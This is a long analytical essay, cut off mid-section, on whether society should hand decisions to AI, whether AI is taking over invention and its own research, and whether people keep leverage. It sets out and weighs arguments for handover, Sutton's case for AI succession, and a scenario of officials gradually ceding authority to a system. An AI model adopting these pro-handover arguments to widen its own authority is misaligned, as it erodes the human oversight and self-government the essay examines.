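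In autumn 2026 the AI industry argued publicly about whether people should let AI make society's decisions. People began to use *handover* for giving AI systems this authority deliberately, rather than losing it in a takeover or by drift. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity should, in many cases, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he distinguished letting AI govern a society from letting it carry out one task from beginning to end. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible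 idea".

It is hard to tell how many people favour handover. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites an estimate by the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community does, and adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing her essay, so her figure is best treated as an impression.

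### Forty lives a year

Suppose a national transplant service has 1,000 donated livers each year and many more patients who need one. When a panel of doctors chooses the recipients, 200 patients a year die while waiting or soon after surgery. When a machine chooses, 160 die. The livers, surgeons and hospitals are the same in both cases, so keeping the panel means 40 more deaths a year.

These figures are invented, but the situation is realistic. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has offered many donated livers to patients based on a computed score. The score estimates how much longer each patient would live over the next five years with a transplant than without one. Surgeons can still turn an offer down.

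### Reasons to hand decisions over

Forty patients would die because the service kept its panel, even though nobody knows in advance which ones. Advocates of handover make the same point about self-driving cars. According to Mills, they argue that once statistics show the cars to be safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, and that refusing to hand over control in such cases becomes irrational or even unethical. The argument is, if anything, stronger for livers, because the doctors on the panel, unlike a driver, risk only other people's lives.

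The researcher Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to all of society in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that they treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. People are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, he writes, and an aligned AI could be better in every respect. Delegating to it might even increase people's effective control. This fits the definition of control as reliably achieving one's goals, since a health service that wants fewer deaths gets closer to its goal by using the machine. Davidson concludes that it "could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, rather than by who makes them.

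He compares human decision-makers to a ten-year-old in charge of big decisions. This comparison gives less support to a permanent handover than it seems to, because parents decide for a child who will later take over. Most societies also let adults run their own lives badly, even when a wiser neighbour could run them better.

A more serious difficulty is that "aligned" doesn't specify whose wishes the machine follows. A machine aligned with the transplant service might protect the service's statistics by avoiding risky patients. One aligned with the health minister would give the minister a power over individual patients that few ministers have now. Davidson expects human wealth, formal office and truthful AI advice to keep the machines' decisions in people's interests. But a formal office can lose its power. British tax officials still work in the king's name, although no king has decided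 for centuries how to spend the money. Davidson could answer that kings lost their power through civil war and the threat of revolution, which is unlike a gradual, unnoticed loss of control to machines.

His answer also shows how limited his claim is. Wealth and office protect people only if people can use them to change what the machines do. So he is arguing that, given strong evidence of deep alignment, machines should make nearly all decisions while people keep some means of overruling them.

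The blogger Scott Alexander seems willing to go further. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned. The transplant service can count deaths and compare them with the panel's record, but governing a civilisation has no comparable record. A machine's success in allocating livers is therefore weak evidence that it should be trusted with everything else.

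The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether more human control over machines is always better. In *A New Control Problem?* (2022) he observes that people admire self-control but condemn one person's complete control over another. The more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want full control over it, at least because of what that would symbolise. If people could regard an AI system as part of themselves, controlling it might count as self-control. Nyholm's argument hardly applies to the liver machine, which is more like a spreadsheet than a person. If complete control over persons is wrong, that is also a reason not to give machines complete control over people.

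Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, and in later interviews that machines will succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence. He reasons that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and build systems well beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people should prepare for this and welcome it because the machines would in a sense be humanity's offspring, rather than because they would bring better outcomes for people.

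Even if Sutton is right about what will happen, it doesn't follow that it would be good. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, makes a similar distinction about his own industry. He believes many of its members silently expect machines to take over the running of society, but only because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026). To welcome succession, one also has to believe that the successors' existence would be worth something. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that present systems are not conscious and cannot feel joy, pain or love. If that remained true of their successors, the world Sutton welcomes would have a great deal of intelligence but no one able to enjoy it. Whether it would remain true is an open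 question.

Some people accept handover only because they see nothing better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that every alternative he knows of is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep control by monitoring AI systems and using aligned ones to stay ahead of misaligned ones. Barak thinks this will fail on the present path, and he does not know a good way to cap the rate of progress. This argument is about what people can do once superintelligence exists, so it gives no reason to hand over decisions that people could safely keep or take back, such as who gets a liver.

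### Someone has to answer

Teslo objects that even if handing control to AI goes well, it is unclear what democracy would mean and when most of humanity would have consented. Such objections rest on different reasons for keeping people in charge, and these reasons may call for different kinds of control. Some might require a doctor to approve every liver allocation, while others might require only that somebody can step in, or that people keep authority over the goals and rules.

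Suppose a 26-year-old woman dies after the machine offers a liver to someone else. Her parents want a person to explain what happened, admit any fault and put it right. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine learns from experience, because its makers could not have predicted what it would do and blaming the machine makes no sense.

Pope Leo XIV has made responsibility central to his teaching on AI. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. According to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

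Offering a patient a liver is plainly a decision about life, but people can oversee such decisions without a doctor approving each offer. Hospitals already answer for infusion pumps, although no nurse approves every drop. The director of the transplant service can answer for the machine in the same way if she chose it, can change or withdraw it, and can lose her job over it. Requiring a doctor's signature could make matters worse, because if the doctor cannot judge the machine's choice, she takes the blame for something she does not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

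A more reliable machine would give fewer families a reason to complain, but it could not resign, pay damages or owe anyone an apology. So the demand for someone answerable would remain however good the machine became. Meeting that demand requires a person with real authority over the system, but the demand gives the service no reason to bring back the panel.

### Understanding and contesting a decision

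The director may not satisfy the parents if she can tell them only that the machine is usually right. The philosopher John Danaher develops this problem in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). An algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. Danaher starts from an old argument for rule by experts: some public decisions have better and worse answers, some people are better at finding the better ones, and so those people should have the authority to decide. By the same reasoning, algorithms should have that authority if they are better still.

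The political philosopher David Estlund replied to the experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher similarly argues that a legitimate procedure must do more than produce good answers. The people it governs must also be able to take part in it and follow its reasons, which they cannot do if its workings are beyond human understanding. He considered both resisting such systems and helping people keep up with them, but doubted that either would fully work.

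The woman's parents could challenge the decision by arguing that the machine used an old blood test, or that it had the facts right but its rule treats young patients unfairly. A sufficiently reliable machine could deal with complaints about facts, perhaps by showing its data and letting an independent system check them, but a complaint about the rule has to reach somebody who can change it.

Neither kind of challenge requires a person to be involved in every decision. A donated liver usually keeps for less than a day, so offers could not wait for appeals. It would be more useful to let patients see their ranking in advance and dispute it with a reviewer who could correct it. Whether such reviewers catch errors in practice is an empirical question.

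Insisting on a machine that people can understand may still mean saving fewer lives. Suppose a simpler machine, whose reasoning doctors and patients could follow, would save 30 of the 40 lives. Choosing it would mean ten more deaths a year than using the opaque machine. Danaher's argument gives a reason to accept some loss for an understandable decision, but does not settle how much. The loss may often be small. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that interpretable models can frequently match opaque ones on important decisions. The panel is not a perfect standard either, because doctors sometimes give reasons that had little to do with their choice.

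The concern grows as more systems become too complex for people to understand. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A patient who does not understand the liver score can still turn to doctors, journalists and members of parliament who do. If those people all depended on machines they could not understand, the right to contest a decision would be much less useful.

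### Changing the goals

People who call the machine better have already chosen a measure, in this case the number of patients who die while waiting or soon after surgery. If the service gave more weight to total years of life, or to treating those who had waited longest, the panel might be better.

The British score shows how much such a choice can matter. It counts only the next five years, so it leaves out the decades of life that a woman of 26 might gain beyond them. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that this put younger patients at a disadvantage. Better predictions would not remove the problem, because even a perfect forecast of five-year survival would leave out everything after the fifth year.

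People also revise their goals when they see what those goals lead to. In the early 1960s a hospital programme in Seattle had too few dialysis machines for its patients with kidney failure. It asked an anonymous committee of seven, most of them not doctors, to choose who would get treatment. The members considered factors such as income, marital status and churchgoing. When *Life* magazine described this in 1962, many readers were appalled. Ten years later Congress extended public insurance to nearly everyone with kidney failure, which largely removed the need to choose.

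The Seattle committee's decisions do not reflect well on human judgement, and a machine could well have chosen more fairly. But a machine that applied the committee's aims more accurately would have improved a practice that the country later rejected. The important change came from people who saw the decisions, disliked the aims and had the power to spend money differently.

People can also gradually lose authority over goals while formally keeping it. In *AI may not take over the world*, the Israeli professor Guy Hochman (2026) imagines a system called Solomon that has no wishes of its own and is very good at solving problems. Officials ask it to halve road deaths, and it proposes automatic speed limits. When they ask how to reach zero, it proposes a ban on driving. To stop terrorism, it asks for everybody's messages and movements. Officials ask whether it can manage without them, and it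 replies that the solution would be 40% less effective. The officials accept every proposal. They set each goal themselves but never decide how much freedom or privacy they are willing to give up for it, and that decision is part of having authority over goals.

This requires a parliament, or some other body that patients accept as legitimate, to set the aims and revisit them, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve individual livers. That body also has to see individual cases, because the death of one young patient may reveal a fault in the aims that doesn't show up in an average.

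An advocate of handover might say that a reliable machine could also revise the goals, by predicting what people would want after years of careful thought and acting on that straight away. The prediction could be useful evidence, but nobody can easily check what people would have concluded from a discussion they never had, whereas the service can check a forecast of survival by waiting to see who lives. If the machine also influences public opinion, it can make its own forecast come true. This reason for people to decide is therefore much harder for a machine to address than the demand for someone answerable or for a way to correct wrong facts.

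### Judgement that weakens without use

People can revise goals well only if they are still good at thinking about them. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Vallor argued that people acquire moral judgement through practice, much as craftsmen acquire their skills. A doctor learns to weigh a frightened patient's hopes against another patient's greater need by doing it repeatedly, with guidance, and by living with the results. If machines make these decisions instead, fewer people will develop the skill. The decline that researchers found among doctors who used AI in colonoscopy was in their ability to spot things on a screen, so it supports Vallor's argument only by analogy.

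Vallor does not think the loss is inevitable, because technology that relieved doctors of routine work might give them more time for hard moral questions. But she rejects the idea that solving problems faster makes a system a better judge. In her 2024 essay, she describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could be "superhuman" merely because it solved problems faster. She assumes that judging well takes more than getting the right result. Someone who doubts this could reply that getting a liver matters more to a patient than being shown empathy.

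Doctors need regular practice to keep their judgement, but they don't need to make every decision. If the panel still decided who received a randomly chosen 5% of the livers, about two more people would die each year. That would be hard to justify to the patients in that 5%, who would face worse odds so that doctors could stay in practice. The service could instead ask doctors to decide past cases and compare their answers with the machine's. This would cause no extra deaths, although Vallor might doubt that people learn moral judgement when nothing is at stake.

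If the machine never failed and its goals never needed changing, doctors could lose this skill, just as most people no longer know how to shoe a horse. The skill matters in practice because of the other reasons for keeping people involved, which require directors, reviewers and members of parliament to judge whether the machine is doing what it should. Vallor would add that good judgement is part of a good human life even if nobody needs it.

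### Errors that reach everyone

A lower error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If one of twenty regional panels adopts a bad rule, it harms a twentieth of the patients, and comparison with the other nineteen regions may expose the problem. If a single national machine adopts the same rule, it harms patients everywhere and leaves no region for comparison.

American kidney medicine provides a real example, although the system was only a formula. From 1999 many laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that adjusted the result upwards for Black patients. This made their kidneys look healthier, so some of these patients qualified for the transplant waiting list later than they should have. In 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to credit those patients for the lost time, and by spring 2024 more than 14,000 had received credit. The equation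 affected so many people for so long partly because it was convenient and widely trusted.

The invented figures show how much a shared error could matter. Suppose the liver machine occasionally develops a hidden fault that causes 200 extra deaths a year. If the service takes two years to find it, 400 people die, which cancels ten years of the machine's usual advantage. The machine would save lives overall only if such faults occurred less than once a decade. If the service found the fault within three months, 50 people would die, and the machine would still save lives overall even if faults occurred every year and a half. How quickly people can detect and stop faults may therefore matter as much as how often they occur.

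This supports having people who can intervene, as well as independent checks. It does not support having a doctor approve each liver offer, since a doctor who saw one at a time could easily miss a pattern across thousands. Using several machines may also help. In *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026), Parekh objects to letting one or two AI systems run things and prefers billions of them working for eight billion people. But different systems can share the same faults. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

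This objection would disappear if the machine were reliable enough, unlike the demand that someone be answerable. But reliability is hard to confirm, because a service that tests the machine on past patients learns little about how it will respond to a new disease or a new kind of surgery.

### Whether deciding has value beyond its results

None of the reasons so far requires the panel to allocate livers. The machine could choose every recipient if a director answered for it, patients could dispute their ranking, independent teams looked for faults, and parliament set the aims. People would still control the service without choosing who gets each liver. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that key decisions "across global society" could pass from humans to machines. A sovereign can delegate almost everything and remain sovereign as long as it can take the power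 back. Many supporters and opponents of handover could accept this arrangement for livers.

They disagree about what should happen if the machine is also better at choosing the aims. Suppose it changes the rules on age and waiting time without asking anyone, and ten years later patients and doctors nearly always prefer its rules to the ones parliament would have passed. The machine explains itself truthfully and corrects its own faults. By Davidson's standard it is hard to say what people have lost, because the decisions were good for them and what they would have wanted.

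Amodei's public statements imply that people lose something when machines decide for them, even if the machines decide better. He wrote that a society should never give up its legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and Castro reports that he compared the question with old arguments about autocracy. A dictator might make better decisions faster, but that would not justify giving up self-government. Amodei does not apply this to every decision. According to Mills, he has said that people will really want to hand safety-critical decisions to AI, but that in many other cases they will prefer to remain in charge, even if they decide worse.

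Someone who cares only about results could argue that people want a say only because they dislike taking orders and feel better when they have one, and that a good machine would take those feelings into account. If that were all that mattered, the machine could hold sham elections and let people believe they had chosen its rules. Most people would object to that even if nobody ever found out, which suggests that they value actually deciding and not just the feeling of it. A defender of results could reply that the objection is a habit left over from a world in which sham elections usually led to bad government.

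Those who value self-determination also have to justify the harm it can do to others. If ten more patients die each year under parliament's rules than would die under the machine's, those patients gain little from having rules made by humans. The risk would be easier to justify if patients had agreed to accept it, but they might vote for the machine instead. Such a vote would be an act of self-determination as long as a later parliament could reverse it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up all his later choices. A permanent handover to the machine would also bind people not yet born, who had no vote on it.

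Better evidence about machines could not settle this disagreement, because people could know that a machine would always choose better aims and still disagree about whether to keep the power to overrule it. If human decisions matter only for their results, people would have no good reason to keep that power, and the deaths caused by keeping it would be needless. If governing themselves is part of what makes people's lives go well, they could have a good reason to keep it, but they would have to decide how many deaths to accept in return.

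## Whether invention itself is passing to machines

Machines already do inventive work, though a machine that could set a society's aims better than its parliament is still hypothetical. Good's argument starts from the premise that machines will come to outdo people at invention. By late 2026, evidence from mathematics and from the companies that build AI was enough to test this premise.

Invention requires choosing a problem, finding a solution, and checking that the solution works. Machines may take over one of these jobs well before the others.

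### Results in mathematics

The best-known result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge chose the problem, which had attracted him since his student days, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

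A computer did most of the checking. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Lean shows that a theorem follows from its definitions, but experts must still confirm that it is the theorem they meant, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The Lean community did so within a day and declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

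Four months earlier this had looked out of reach. In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models bridge gaps with plausible filler. Lean largely removes that problem, since it rejects any step with a gap. Buzzard's remark still partly applies if proofs are meant to help people understand, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have no readable account of why.

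Machines had more independence in an earlier case. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents, directed by its mathematicians, had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that the result passed a check in Lean. People had chosen the problem, which was one of seven prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000. The origin of the method is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the proof after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this, according to Scientific American.

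In both cases people chose the problem, but they picked one that mathematicians already considered important, which takes much less work than thinking of a good new one. The results are strong evidence that machines can now produce solutions that the best specialists could not, but they are little help in judging whether machines can also find the problems worth solving.

### Machines that help to build machines

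Good's argument depends most on one kind of invention, the design of better AI. The most detailed company account of this work is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, an estimate the company thinks is also somewhat high.

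Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

A more open project tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a well-trained strong model that the researchers closed. Two people closed 23% in about a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

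Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in a second test, described in a footnote, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time across 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. A model with this record is good for a second opinion when a researcher is stuck, but it would be a poor replacement for a researcher who is doing well. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

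OpenAI has published fewer figures that are easy to interpret. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing power used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. It is hard to tell how much more valuable without the starting share, since a 100-fold rise could take the share from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

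### An outside measurement

Companies have reasons to exaggerate such figures, so an outside check is valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough so far. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

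Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

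METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. But people also had new ideas in this period. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

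Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. The redactions are a reason to treat the attribution to AI as expert judgement, but it still has some value because METR saw the evidence and chose the conclusion.

The company's public wording had been more cautious. In an August document, it stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the document's private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning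 threshold for automated research.

### When improvement speeds itself up

An intelligence explosion requires more than a single doubling of the pace of progress. Each improvement would have to make the next one arrive sooner, even though ideas become harder to find. A simple model shows how these two effects compete.

Suppose AI does the research, so that research effort is proportional to the capability of the software. Let r be the number of times capability doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. For capability to double once, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. But the software doing the work is now twice as capable, so it supplies that effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

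2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before.

If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, the next takes about 10.7 months, and the one after that is shorter again. If r is 0.7, the next takes about 16.2 months. These differences compound, so ten doublings, or a gain of about a thousandfold, would take a little over six years if r is 1.2 and more than fifty if r is 0.7.

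Current estimates of r are close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues get a value of about 1 because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year, while research effort has roughly tripled. Their figures for effort are rough and date mostly from before AI did much of the work. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of about 1.2, with a wide range that extended below 1.

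*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the estimates in both directions. Computing power grew quickly during the years they cover, so some gains credited to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. On the other hand, even a great many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If better AI supplies the genius, counting it as a larger number of ordinary researchers understates its value.

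The model also assumes that doubling capability doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a measurement. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. If AI now makes Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, each point added about 9%, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching 15% a point would have required AI to make them about nine times as productive.

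This suggests that the feedback was real but too weak to sustain itself. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and the engineers' labour is only part of research effort, so the true return may have been below 9%. But this return is an average over more than a year, during which it seems to have been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

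### Computing power, experiments and factories

Ajeya Cotra's reading of the METR assessment, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), shows how much the other inputs matter. Capability depends on both software and the computing power used for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra puts the required speedup at about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

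Cotra takes this as a sign of how much AI is already doing, and worries that the process will compound. By the same arithmetic, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, which shows how much the lack of other inputs holds progress back. According to Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Unless those experiments can be run with much less computing power, faster researchers will spend more of their time waiting for results.

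Economists haven't settled how far labour can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. One version of the analysis found that labour could substitute for computing power quite easily, and another found that it hardly could.

People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concludes that an intelligence explosion requires better software both to let the same chips do more research and to quickly reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The weaker of these two effects determines whether progress accelerates. A laboratory with ten times as many agents gains little if all of them wait for the same few people to choose among their results. Anthropic has already found that human review of code has become a bottleneck.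 If such work took up 5% of a project's time and machines did the rest instantly, the project would go at most twenty times as fast.

Progress can also accelerate for a while and then fade. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, but further improvements to that process barely help. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will probably improve some parts of training much more than others.

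AI progress also faces physical limits, because chips need factories and computing centres need land and electricity. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 computing-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. But the simple model also leaves out a feedback that could speed up progress, in which better AI earns more money to buy more chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

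### The case against self-improvement

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. He thinks making language models larger will not be nearly enough and that many key innovations are still missing. He dismisses the idea that models will find those innovations themselves as an old trope, which he traces to Good, and calls it a way to discuss science fiction "without actually engaging with relevant technical details".

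That last charge is weaker than it was. Economists have written down the conditions for self-improvement and tried to measure them, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded that they were probably not met. METR then measured a faster pace inside a company and judged that AI was causing most of it. Newport published before that assessment, but to maintain his objection he would have to explain METR's finding. He could reply that Anthropic's models are getting better at tests with clear answers, which is not the same as making the missing innovations. METR's estimate doesn't rule this out, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

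Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, make the sceptical case more precisely. They compare an AI agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can strip the low branches very quickly and still be no use for the high ones. If research is like this, the first results from AI will look spectacular, and progress will then slow as the easy improvements run out.

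The mathematical results count against one form of this argument. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so machines are not confined to problems that people find easy. They have done best on problems where a computer or a quick experiment can check the answer. Lean can check a proof in number theory, and a timer can show whether code runs faster. There is no comparable check for a new theory of education, or for the design of a city that people will live in for a century.

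This suggests a narrower scepticism that fits the evidence better than Newport's. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term on tasks whose results are easy to check than across the whole economy. AI research includes many such tasks, so it could speed up sharply while progress elsewhere stays uneven. Some of the gains would probably still spread. A system that searched only for higher test scores might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

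### Why forecasts differ

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research run from 2027 to about 2032. Cotra writes that if the acceleration METR measured compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Forecasters were much more cautious in an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%.

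In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that the doubled pace at Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario. He also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa of METR, based on the AI Futures Project's work, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, but he published it in February, before most of the results described here.

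Some of this disagreement arises because people are forecasting different events. AI could do nearly all AI research without causing an explosion, if r is below 1, and an explosion in software could happen years before machines replaced plumbers. The rest is mostly about whether a trend measured over one year will continue. Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This is a reason to take early dates seriously, but the same forecasters could still overestimate next year's progress if a bottleneck appears.

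### Choosing what to invent

Taken literally, Good's claim is that people would no longer need to invent. This is becoming true for problems that people have stated precisely and whose solutions a computer can check, and it may already be nearly true in parts of mathematics. It isn't yet true of invention in general. Alpöge's direction mattered to the Riemann proof, and good researchers at Anthropic still chose better next steps than Claude in the spring of 2026. People also write the scoring rules, build the laboratories and confirm that a formal statement means what they intended.

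Most of these contributions are skills, and machines may acquire them. Even taste, as researchers call a sense of which problems can be solved, leaves a record of successes and failures that a machine can learn from. Deciding which problem is worth solving is different. Suppose a company has a machine that can design a protein to bind to any target. The company could use it to look for a treatment for sleeping sickness, which mostly affects poor people in rural Africa, or for a cream that smooths wrinkles. Laboratory tests can show whether either protein works, but not which one the company should develop. The machine could predict how many people each would help and how much money each would make, but somebody would still have to decide how much to value the help and the money.

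A company could also delegate the decision about what its inventions are for, but using a machine that invents better than people doesn't require this. Even when humans did all the inventing, governments, investors and firms made this decision, and most people had little say. But the decision-makers had to find researchers willing to do the work, and some researchers refused to build weapons. If machines do the work, the decision-makers no longer need researchers' consent.

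## Whether people keep bargaining power when their work is no longer needed

A researcher who refuses to build a weapon has leverage, which is the ability to withhold something from others or impose a penalty on them. Most people's leverage comes from more ordinary work. Employers have to pay enough to keep them, and governments need their taxes and the obedience of those who serve as soldiers and clerks. If machines did all of that work, people would still have their votes, their property and the law. But election results, title deeds and court orders have force only because someone enforces them, and for now that is done by people who could refuse.

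Optimists answer either that human work would stay valuable or that people could keep their bargaining power without it.

### Work that machines leave to people

The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. His argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the work that requires them to give up the least.

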